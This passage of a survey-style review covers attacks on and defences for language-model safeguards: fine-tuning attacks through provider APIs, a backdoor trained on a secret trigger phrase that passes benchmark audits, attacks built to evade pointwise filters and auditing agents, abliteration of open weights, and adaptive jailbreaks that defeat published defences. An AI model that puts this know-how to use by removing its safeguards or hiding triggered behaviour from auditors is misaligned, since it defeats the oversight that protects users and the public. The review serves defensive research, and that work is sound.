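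Screening also burdens honest customers, who must let the provider inspect data that may be private or commercially valuable. The filter can also make mistakes. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that the service had rejected a training file as unsafe for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models, although it had accepted the same file for GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's public moderation model had flagged nothing in it. Nobody else can check whether the file was as harmless as the customer believed. If the account is accurate, OpenAI was screening data for its newer models more strictly than its public moderation model did, and customers could not predict whether a file would pass.

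### Adding refusals to the training data

A provider can also add its own examples to the training data a customer uploads. Qi and colleagues mixed harmful requests paired with refusals into three kinds of data for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table gives the harmfulness rate, with the number of added refusals in brackets.

| Customer's data | Before fine-tuning | No refusals added | Fewest added | More added | Most added |
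|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 72.1% (10) | 26.4% (50) | 23.0% (100) |
| 10 obedience examples | 0% | 87.3% | 43.3% (3) | 40.0% (5) | 13.0% (10) |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 21.8% (250) | 19.7% (500) | 22.1% (1,000) |

Adding refusals made the model safer in every case, but never as safe as it was before fine-tuning. After training on 100 harmful examples and 100 refusals, it still answered almost a quarter of the harmful instructions, which is enough for an attacker. The effect may have been weaker on Alpaca because 1,000 refusals are only about 2% of that dataset. Qi and colleagues were not surprised by the shortfall, because OpenAI had trained the original model with RLHF and they were adding only supervised examples. They did not measure whether the added refusals made the model worse at the customer's task.

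Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment, a method from 2024, reduces the number of refusal examples needed to keep a fine-tuned model safe. The provider puts a secret piece of text before each refusal example, so that the model learns to associate the text with refusing, and later adds the same text to every request to the customer's model. In the experiments that introduced the method, as few as 11 such examples made maliciously fine-tuned models about as safe as the originals. The method works only while the provider controls what reaches the model, and presumably only while the text stays secret, because a customer who knew it could train against it.

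### Testing the finished model

If the provider can't tell from the data what a model will learn, it can test the model after training. Qi and colleagues showed that such a test can miss harmful behavior. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer harmful requests that contained a secret trigger phrase and to refuse the rest. On 330 harmful instructions without the trigger, the model's harmfulness rate was 4.2%, close to the original model's 1.8%. With the trigger added, the rate was 63.3%.

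Hiding the attack behind a trigger phrase made it weaker than the version without one, but an auditor is very unlikely to guess the phrase, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 33 trillion three-token phrases. The phrase appears in the training data, so an auditor who reads the data and tests the model has a much better chance of finding it than one who only runs a benchmark.

According to the safety section of OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, the company tests each fine-tuned model on a benchmark covering 13 categories, including threats, instructions for self-harm and advice on illegal acts. If too many of the model's replies in a category fail, OpenAI blocks its deployment and tells the customer which categories it failed. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, described a similar process in 2025. It stops a fine-tuning job if the training data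 contains harmful content above a set severity, and tests the resulting model before the customer can deploy it.

These tests can also reject models trained by honest customers. In another forum thread, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported retraining GPT-4.1 mini on a dataset that had passed before, with the same settings and random seed, only for the new model to fail. Someone replied that OpenAI had issued an update to stop this from happening again.

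### Later attacks on the services

By 2025 an attacker had to get past both a data filter and a test of the finished model. At the EMNLP conference that year, the non-profit research organisation FAR.AI reported that a method it called jailbreak-tuning had removed the safeguards of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through the companies' fine-tuning services.

In *No, of Course I Can!*, Kazdan, Puri and colleagues (2026) found that earlier fine-tuning attacks act mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. A provider can therefore block them by having the original model write those tokens, as the work on shallow safety alignment would predict. Kazdan and colleagues then built an attack that affects the reply beyond those tokens, so this defence doesn't stop it. The attack succeeded on 57% of requests with GPT-4o and 72% with Claude Haiku. OpenAI paid the researchers a $2,000 bug bounty,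 and Anthropic acknowledged the attack as a vulnerability.

Anthropic had told customers that its fine-tuning technique preserved the Claude 3 family's low risk of harmful outputs. That may be true with ordinary training data, but a 72% attack success rate suggests it is not true when the customer is an attacker.

### Why checking examples one by one is not enough

Defenders could in principle use each of these attacks to build a better filter, but Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that no filter of the usual kind can reliably stop such attacks. These filters use "pointwise" detection, which judges each training example, or each exchange with the finished model, on its own.

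Davies and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, assume that providers must allow some requests containing harmful text, such as requests to translate or classify it. They also assume that a model's replies vary in ways nobody would find suspicious, as they normally do. Under these assumptions, they show that an attacker can assemble training data in which every example is harmless and ordinary, and the harm lies only in how the examples relate to one another.

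To see why a better filter doesn't help, suppose it gives each example x a value f(x) of 1 if it looks harmful and 0 if not, and the provider rejects a dataset of n examples when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i) > k$$

If the filter wrongly flags 1% of ordinary examples, it will flag about 10 in an honest dataset of 1,000 and about 10 in a malicious dataset of the same size made of equally ordinary examples. Lowering the rejection threshold k rejects more honest customers along with the attackers, and a more accurate filter flags fewer examples in both datasets.

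Davies and colleagues tested the attack on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The fine-tuned models answered harmful multiple-choice questions. The attack evaded OpenAI's safeguards and also the team's own stronger monitoring system that caught other fine-tuning attacks.

The demonstration is narrower than the argument. An answer to a question with four options conveys at most two bits, far less than a set of instructions, and the attackers already had similar questions with known answers to train on. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that other attacks are more practical. They sketch an extension to longer answers but did not test it. They also leave open how well a provider could detect attacks by examining many examples together, though they warn that such auditing is expensive and prone to false alarms.

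### Audits that combine the data and the model

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, tried to judge the whole fine-tuning job at once. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, working as an agent that could choose its own next steps. It could read the training data, question both the original and the fine-tuned model, and run safety tests. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10, and the provider would block jobs that scored above some threshold.

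They tested it on eight attacks, including that of Kazdan and colleagues, and on five harmless fine-tuned models. All eight attacks worked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service despite its defences. For each set of tools, they audited each of the 13 models 20 times, which gave 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless models. The table shows the share of attack audits in which the agent detected the attack when the threshold allowed 1% or 5% false alarms.

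| Tools available to the auditor | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test of 330 harmful requests | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data, questions and standard test | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Training data, questions and a test adapted to the suspected attack | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus a summary of the whole dataset | 4.2% | 59.5% |
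| The same, plus the ability to run code | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The standard test alone missed most attacks because several models misbehaved only when prompted in the format they had learned in training. The auditor could work out that format from the training data and test for it, even when the attack used a cipher.

Egler and colleagues' main result is a detection rate of 56.2% at a 1% false alarm rate, but that figure is fragile because 1% means a single mistaken audit among 100 audits of harmless models. Removing the ability to run code cuts detection to 4.2% at this threshold but hardly changes it at 5%. With no false alarms allowed, the full set of tools catches 6.2% of attacks, while the simpler set with the adapted test catches 45.3%. It is safer to conclude that an auditor with the data and both models catches roughly half of these attacks, about twice as many as one with the data alone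 at the stricter threshold. The attacks were also hard to detect, since existing defences had missed them all.

Some of the false alarms were arguably correct, because the auditor had noticed weakened refusals in models that Egler and colleagues had labelled harmless.

Even a 1% false-positive rate produces many false alarms at a large service. Suppose 10 of 10,000 jobs are attacks. An auditor that detects 56.2% of attacks would catch about 6 of them and also flag about 100 honest jobs, so only about one in 19 flagged jobs would be an attack. A provider could have a person review the flagged jobs, but could hardly ban every customer who submitted one.

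### Watching customers and their requests

A provider can also monitor how a customer uses the model. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes such a system for GPT-5 and later models. OpenAI sorts requests by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk ones gets error messages and a warning by email. If it continues, usually for more than seven days, it loses access. OpenAI can also block a single user of a customer's product, and may currently do so over suspicious biological or chemical activity.

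Counting risky requests over time uses more evidence than judging a single request, but the count rises only if the classifier flags some requests as risky. Davies and colleagues designed their attack to make each request and reply look harmless. Output classifiers, which block harmful replies regardless of changes to the model's weights, face the same difficulty. Kazdan and colleagues also report that their attack produces replies that evade output filters.

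A company could vet its customers instead of inferring their intentions from their training data. It could offer fine-tuning only to organisations it knows, or withhold its strongest models from new accounts. None of the tests above measured how much this would help, and a vetted customer can still weaken a model's refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues pointed out that it was unclear who, if anyone, would be liable if a customer removed a model's safeguards and someone came to harm. In a policy brief for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, they argued that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. Testing a model before its release, as proposed US rules would have required, does not cover the changes customers make afterwards.

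### What the large providers offer in late 2026

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, organisations have also needed to have used a fine-tuned model within the previous 60 days to start new jobs. From 6 January 2027, existing customers will be unable to start any. Fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI has scheduled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, the models attacked in 2023, for shutdown on 23 October 2026.

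OpenAI gave no reason in its notice, so the closure is not evidence that it considered fine-tuning impossible to secure. For now, the data filter and the 13-category test apply to the remaining customers. The request monitoring may not cover their models, because OpenAI describes it as applying to GPT-5 and later models, and its fine-tuning guide uses the older GPT-4.1 family as examples.

Anthropic said in its documentation in early 2026 that its own API did not offer fine-tuning, and told interested customers to ask their contact at the company. The public option was Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, which made fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku generally available on 1 November 2024 (AWS, *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, 2024). Claude 3 Haiku was the only Claude model listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, and customers could train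 it in only one region, in the western United States.

That route has also closed. Claude 3 Haiku became a "Legacy" model in that region on 10 March 2026, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, and Amazon accepts no new fine-tuning jobs for such models. Amazon removed the model there on 10 September. Any fine-tuning of newer Claude models would therefore depend on a private arrangement.

Google still offers the service. The mid-2026 version of Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as an example and recommends at least 100 to 500 training examples. Customers can set the number of passes over the data, the size of the added weights and a multiplier for the learning rate. The multiplier could matter for safety, since higher learning rates generally weakened Llama 2's refusals more.

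Google's instructions for creating a tuning job include an optional evaluation of the finished model, with fluency as the example metric, but no safety test. Google may well screen data or replies without mentioning it there. Its customers and outside researchers have less information than OpenAI's, who can look up the categories in which a model has to pass.

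## Open-weight models built to resist retraining (2023 to 2026)

A developer that publishes a model's weights can protect them only before release. Nothing stored in the weights can prevent retraining, so researchers have tried to make it difficult, ideally so difficult that an attacker would gain nothing by starting from the published model.

### Self-destructing models

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, set out this aim before the fine-tuning attacks of 2023, and presented the work at a conference that August. They wanted a model that stays useful for its intended tasks but gives no head start on a harmful one. For an attacker with n training examples, they define the head start as

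$$\mathcal{E}^{n} = \max_{f}\, M\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) \;-\; \max_{f}\, M\big(f(\theta_r, D_n)\big)$$

where θ stands for the published weights, θᵣ for random ones, D for the attacker's examples, f for any training procedure the attacker can afford, and M for performance on the harmful task afterwards. If the best procedure reaches 90% accuracy from the published weights and 70% from random ones, the head start is 20 points. The defence succeeds if the difference is zero or less.

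Their method repeatedly simulates an attacker by training a copy of the model on the harmful task for a few steps, then adjusts the original weights so that such a copy would do worse. It also trains the original model on the task it should still be able to do.

Henderson and colleagues tested their defence on a very small language model and a collection of professional biographies. They wanted the model to remain able to identify a person's profession but become useless for identifying gender. They replaced all the pronouns, because otherwise even a randomly initialised model learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so the pretrained model had almost no head start for the defence to remove. The simulated attacks used to train the defence lasted up to 16 steps. The real attacker could train for up to 1,000 steps and try 50 combinations of settings, but did no better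 than when starting from random weights, however much data was available. A simpler defence that did not simulate the attacker's training had no effect.

Sorting biographies is a far narrower task than answering harmful questions. The defender also has to know the harmful task in advance and have data for it. Henderson and colleagues acknowledged both limits and expected attackers to overcome some versions of the method.

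### Tampering Attack Resistance

In August 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the same idea to Llama 3 8B. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), works as follows:

1. The developer starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training.
2. In the inner loop, the program fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
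3. It measures how unsafe the copy has become, using a tamper-resistance loss, and calculates the gradient of that loss.
4. In the outer loop, it uses this gradient to change the original weights, together with a second gradient that preserves the model's general abilities.
5. It discards the copy and starts again with another simulated attack.

The whole procedure minimises

$$\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}\big(\text{attack}(\theta)\big)\Big] \;+\; \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta)$$

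where the first term is the average loss after an attack, the second measures damage to ordinary abilities, and the two λ's set their relative importance. Working out exactly how each original weight affects the end of a 64-step attack is impractical. TAR therefore treats the attack as a fixed shift and applies the gradient from the attacked copy directly to the original.

In a toy model with one weight, the weight starts at its safest value, 2, and a simulated attack lowers it by 1.5, to 0.5. If the loss is the squared distance from 2, the loss at 0.5 is 2.25 and its slope is −3. An outer step of size 0.1 applies that slope to the original weight, raising it to 2.3. The next attack of the same length ends at 0.8, where the loss is 1.44. But an attacker who trains twice as long ends at −0.7, far from the safe value.

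The choice of loss mattered a great deal. Henderson and colleagues had trained the model to make the attacker's loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on hazardous knowledge, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell again. They got better results by training the attacked copy to spread its probability evenly over possible next tokens, which eventually hindered the simulated attacker at every step.

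They tested knowledge with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons development, where guessing scores 25%. For each subject they ran 24 or 26 different attacks, each 500 steps long by default. The last two columns give accuracy on MMLU, excluding questions related to the hazardous subject.

| Subject | WMDP, undefended | TAR, before attack | TAR, average after attack | MMLU, undefended | MMLU, TAR |
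|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

Earlier methods for removing knowledge did much worse. One of them, RMU, had cut the biosecurity score to 31.2%, but the same attacks raised it back to 64.9%. TAR's average results include some failures, because it was less resistant to certain LoRA-style attacks and unfamiliar learning rates. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by 7 to 13 points.

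TAR was much weaker at protecting refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the average attack success rate on HarmBench was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama 3 (the paper's text gives TAR's figure as 61.7%). The model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The abstract says that attackers cannot remove TAR's safeguards "even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning", which fits the knowledge test results far better than the refusal results.

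### Representation noising

RepNoise, which Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Representation Noising*, pushes the activations that harmful text produces towards random noise instead of simulating an attack. The activations then carry less information about how a harmful answer continues, which leaves less for fine-tuning to recover. Rosati and colleagues presented it as the first defence for text generation that still works when the developer has no control over the weights, but they claimed this only for attacks that use the same kind of harmful data as the defence.

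In Tamirisa and colleagues' refusal test, attacks on a RepNoise model succeeded 74.5% of the time, so it resisted them no better than ordinary Llama 3 did. The comparison is not exact because the RepNoise model used the older Llama 2.

### Small changes of set-up

In December 2024, a team that included Qi, Wei and Carlini re-tested RepNoise and TAR. According to *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026), they found that the original conclusions about the defences' durability did not hold after a change of random seed, training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt template or fine-tuning data.

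An attacker can make any of these changes without understanding the defence. A different seed may only change the order of the training examples, so if a defence holds under one seed and fails under another, an attacker only has to rerun the same attack with another seed.

Papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. A 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), puts the best result confirmed by outside testers at several hundred steps. *TamperBench* provides a common test to replace these separate evaluations. For each combination of model and attack, its software tries 40 sets of training settings and keeps the most harmful result in which the model loses no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

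One study ran nine attacks against 21 models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with published defences. For every model, at least one attack raised the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 out of 1. With TAR, one of the defences, the highest score after an attack was 0.12 lower than for undefended Llama 3. But even before any attack, the TAR model's MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18%, compared with 45% for the original. Eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

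Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to each of three models themselves. Four of the defences left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both chat models. Their version of TAR reduced average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

Some defences helped against a much weaker attack, a short training run in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. With well-chosen settings, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3 8B's harmfulness score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, no version of Booster or TAR kept the score below 0.82. These methods may therefore help against accidental contamination of training data, but they do not stop someone who deliberately sets out to remove the refusals.

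### Training for longer

Zloczower and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker keeps fine-tuning without changing the method. They applied six defences, not including TAR or RepNoise, to four models. They then fine-tuned each defended model with three passes through 9,000 harmful examples, at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs.

Harmfulness was higher after fine-tuning than at release in all 72 cases, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528.

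Harmfulness rose in every run, though the smallest rise was only 0.022. One defence, VAA, kept Zephyr 7B's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout, but that model had already lost much of its ability before the attack (it scored 0.425 on a set of four tests, compared with 0.664 undefended). In some other runs the attack made the model harmful but also less capable. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that the defences mostly delay an attack. That may overstate their effect, because in most runs harmfulness rose during the first pass over the data, at about the same point as in the undefended model.

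They trace the problem to how developers build these defences. Each one works only within a certain distance of the original weights, or against a simulated attack of a certain length, and an attacker can exceed either limit, as in the one-weight example above.

### Attacks that need no training

All of these methods guard against retraining, but a model that already contains the answer can give it without being retrained. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) tested TAR and a newer defence, SEAM, against prefilling and against abliteration, which removes a model's refusal direction.

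SEAM, a modern self-destructing model, is trained so that the gradients for harmful and ordinary text point in opposite directions and learning one undoes the other. If the harmful gradient is (3, 1) and the ordinary one is (−2, 1), their dot product is −5, and a training step of size 0.01 on harmful data raises the loss on ordinary text by about 0.05. Abliteration uses no training steps, so it does not trigger this damage.

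The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to requests from the BeaverTails dataset.

| Model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
| SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |

In the abliteration figures, a request counts as answered if any of 96 versions of the edit worked. This matters little for SEAM, where a single version chosen in advance still succeeded on 58% of requests. But for TAR, a single version succeeded on only 6%, barely more than with no attack.

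It is hard to tell how well TAR resists attacks. In another of Kuo and colleagues' experiments, with the same base model and dataset, abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time. Their HarmBench results also conflict, with 33% in one table and 77% in another for what seems to be the same search. TAR had again damaged the model, lowering its MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%, and a less capable model may give fewer answers that a judge counts as harmful.

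In the experiment with the 83% result, ordinary fine-tuning attacks succeeded 76.6% of the time against the undefended model, 75.8% against RepNoise and 50.4% against TAR. Kuo and colleagues combined TAR with ART, their own defence against abliteration, and reduced the success rate to 43.0% for fine-tuning and 67.0% for abliteration. They conclude that a robust defence would have to remove the harmful knowledge itself.

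### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Removing knowledge from a finished model had proved unreliable, since fine-tuning could restore what RMU had removed. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning dangerous knowledge in the first place. They built a multi-stage filter to remove documents relevant to biological threats from the pretraining data, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the rest.

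Fine-tuning on a hundred examples can remove a model's refusals, but it can't teach the model a body of knowledge it never acquired. The models pretrained on filtered data resisted fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues report that this is more than ten times the resistance of existing defences applied after pretraining, and they found no loss of unrelated abilities.

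This is the best-supported case of tamper resistance so far, partly because the explanation for it is simple. The resistance still has a limit. Pretraining a model of this size takes hundreds of billions of tokens, so 300 million is far less than 1% of the original training, and an attacker with enough relevant text could keep going. But gathering that text takes effort, and the training costs much more than the few dollars needed to remove refusals.

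O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information in its prompt, such as text supplied by a search tool. This is the main limit of filtering. It removes dangerous knowledge from the model but not the ability to read and reason, so it protects least against an attacker who already has the right documents and wants help understanding them. The researchers therefore recommend combining filtering with other defences.

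Filtering also has to happen before pretraining, so it can't protect a model that already exists. It seems best suited to subjects with a specialised literature that a developer can identify and do without. It seems less suited to fraud and harassment, which depend on general knowledge of people and language that a useful model needs.

### Letting the attacked model give false answers

Fool's Gold, a defence that Russinovich proposed in 2026, leaves the model's knowledge intact and its refusals removable. The released model refuses harmful requests as usual. Once someone abliterates it, it answers them fluently but tends to get a critical detail wrong. An attacker who can't tell which answers are wrong would have to check them all, which is slow and expensive in chemistry and biology, the subjects tested.

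During training, the program applies a simulated abliteration to the model and trains the altered version to give false answers. It also trains the unaltered version, which shares the same weights, to keep refusing harmful requests and to answer ordinary ones as before. In a second stage, the program samples answers from the attacked model, has a judge look for errors, and trains the model to prefer the flawed answers to the usable ones.

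An experiment with a harmless behaviour shows that the training can make the behaviour depend on the attack. Russinovich trained Qwen3 14B to produce a fixed marker phrase in response to certain prompts. When the training simulated abliteration, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of replies before a real abliteration and 99.98% after it. With ordinary training, the phrase appeared in 78.31% of replies before and 0.14% after.

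On hazardous requests, seven of eight models met the criteria that Russinovich had set in advance. The criteria required at least 40% of answers to contain a fatal flaw, an error that would make the procedure fail. The eighth model, Qwen3.5 9B, reached only 20%. The table covers four of the seven models that met the criteria. Its last column shows how many of 24 procedures an attacker could reconstruct correctly by comparing 64 answers to the same request.

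| Model | Fatally flawed answers after attack, undefended | With Fool's Gold | Procedures reconstructed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 19% | 90% | 2 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2% | 86% | 6 of 24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45% | 73% | not measurable |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 13% | 51% | 15 of 24 |

An attacker can identify correct details by comparing the model's answers if those details recur and the false ones vary. This method largely defeats the defence on Qwen3.5 27B. Qwen3 14B tends to repeat the same false details, so agreement between its answers can mislead the attacker. The undefended version of Qwen3 14B allowed 18 of the 24 reconstructions.

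Further training did not always help the attacker either. The single-prompt method of Russinovich and colleagues removed the defended Qwen3 14B's refusals but left 53% to 65% of its answers fatally flawed. The method rewards detailed, compliant answers even if they are false. Most benchmarks also score such answers highly, so they would record the defence as a failure. On hazardous requests from StrongREJECT, the attacked Gemma model scored 0.80 for apparent quality, although 86% of its answers were fatally flawed.

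An attacker with another source of information can do much better. When Russinovich trained the attacked Qwen model on hazardous answers from a different model, the share of its answers with fatal flaws fell from 83% to 30%. The defence had lost most of its effect, although the retrained model still stated only 38% of the critical details correctly, compared with 53% for the undefended one. The defence also does nothing against jailbreak prompts, because these leave the weights unchanged, and it is useless if an undefended version of the same model is already public, as is the case for nearly every open-weight model now in circulation.

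False instructions can also be more dangerous than correct ones. In an audit, 6.9% of the defended models' answers potentially increased the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. Anyone who downloads a modified copy without knowing about the defence is at risk. Russinovich raises these objections himself and says the study does not establish a safe way to write the false answers. He has released none of the defended models.

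The size of the effect is uncertain too. GPT-4.1 judged most of the answers. An expert in the field checked a sample and confirmed 86% of its fatal verdicts, but was stricter about the answers it had passed. Adjusting for the expert's judgements roughly halved the estimated benefit, though it remained positive for the models audited.

### Testing the worst case before release

A developer that can't rely on its safeguards surviving can assume they will fail and measure what the model could do without them. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, July 2025) found no sign in public disclosures that leading developers of open-weight models did this rigorously. Meta, for example, generally did not publish quantitative estimates of dangerous capabilities for its Llama models.

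OpenAI published such a test the following month, when it released the gpt-oss models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company, acting as a well-resourced attacker, tried to make gpt-oss as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text.

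An attacker might go beyond removing refusals and teach the model new skills. A model with web access can also look up knowledge it lacks, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models.

The maliciously trained gpt-oss performed worse than o3, an OpenAI model available only as a hosted service. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" capability in both domains under its Preparedness Framework, which sets its risk thresholds. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss may have slightly increased biological capabilities but did not substantially advance the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

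The comparison was a sound basis for that decision, within limits. Few attackers have OpenAI's experience with reinforcement learning, so the test probably came closer to the worst case than a standard fine-tuning attack would. But it covered only two kinds of harm and the training methods of August 2025, and the weights will remain available as methods improve. Each new model also needs its own test, and a developer whose model failed could not rely on any of the refusal defences above.

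Developers without OpenAI's resources can at least use TamperBench to search over known attacks. Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring a model's harmfulness and abilities repeatedly during an attack, and comparing the results with those of an undefended model under the same attack. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on how much ability a model could lose, the search selected a version of Qwen3 8B that looked very harmful but would be of little use to an attacker, because its MMLU-Pro accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%.

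## Defending deployed models against jailbreak prompts (2024 to 2026)

The first defences against jailbreak prompts, such as perplexity filters and SmoothLLM, worked mainly against adversarial suffixes. From 2024, developers tried to make the model itself harder to jailbreak, including with prompts written in ordinary language, and then added stronger classifiers around it.

### Training the model to resist

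Adversarial training makes attacks part of safety training. In its full form it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{a\in A}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}(\theta;\,x,a)\Big]$$

where x is a harmful request, A is a set of possible attacks (all suffixes of 20 tokens, for example), and the loss is large when the model fails to refuse x under attack a. The inner step searches for the attack that works best on the current model. The outer step trains the model to refuse it, and the search starts again. TAR has the same two-level structure, but its simulated attacker changes the weights instead of the prompt.

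One version of adversarial training takes less compute because it uses a fixed list of known attacks, but it doesn't directly train the model to refuse attacks missing from the list. HarmBench used something close to the full form in 2024, training a model against suffixes that GCG kept revising as the model changed. The resulting model resisted GCG, but Andriushchenko and colleagues broke it with a different kind of attack.

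Defenses for image models had a similar history. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that training image models on precomputed attacks failed as soon as attackers adapted. Searching for new attacks during training made the models meaningfully more robust, but only against the kinds of attack included in the search. Researchers could define that set for images as all tiny changes to the pixels, but nobody has a comparable definition of all the ways to word a request.

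Circuit breakers, which Andy Zou (the first author of the GCG paper) and others introduced in 2024, avoid listing attacks and act on the harmful reply itself. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model and trains another copy with two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}=\max\big(0,\ \cos(h_{\text{old}},h_{\text{new}})\big),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}=\lVert h_{\text{old}}-h_{\text{new}}\rVert$$

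Zou's team trained a copy of the model using two losses that compare its activations with the original model's on the same text. On harmful text, the first loss pushes the copy's activation away from the original's until the two are perpendicular. For example, if the original activation is (3, 4), an activation of (−4, 3) brings this loss to zero. On ordinary text, the second loss keeps the copy's activations close to the original's. A jailbreak may still get the trained model to start a harmful answer, but the altered activations no longer lead to a coherent continuation. Zou's team reported large drops in attack success, including for attacks they had not trained on, with little loss of ability. Nasr and colleagues later built an attack specifically for this defense, and it succeeded 100% of the time on HarmBench.

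OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment for its reasoning models in December 2024. To create training examples, OpenAI gives a model the written safety rules with a request and has it reason about which rules apply before replying. A second model selects the best examples. OpenAI then trains on these examples with the rules removed from the prompt, so that the model has to recall them. It also uses reinforcement learning, in which a judge with access to the rules scores the replies.

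In principle, this addresses both of the 2023 explanations for jailbreaks. A model that decodes a Base64 request while reasoning can check the decoded text against a rule on that subject, even if its safety training contained no Base64. It can also revise its decision before it starts the reply. OpenAI reported better resistance to jailbreaks and fewer mistaken refusals. Less independent evidence exists for this method than for circuit breakers, because outside testers usually test a finished product in which it is one of several layers of defense.

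### Attackers who adapt

Nasr and colleagues, a team with members from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The original tests had used fixed collections of old prompts, or general-purpose searches such as GCG with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead chose and tuned an attack for each defence.

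The automated attacks all repeatedly propose prompts, score the results, select the best and update how they propose new ones. In one version, reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attacks. In another, a genetic algorithm keeps the most successful prompts and a language model suggests changes to them. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

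| Defence | How it works | Success of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat the trusted instructions | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety prompt | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Reroute harmful activations | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter the input | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters the input | 71% |
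| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

MetaSecAlign had reported that 2% of the attacks in a standard fixed set succeeded. The two remaining defences, StruQ and Data Sentinel, also failed.

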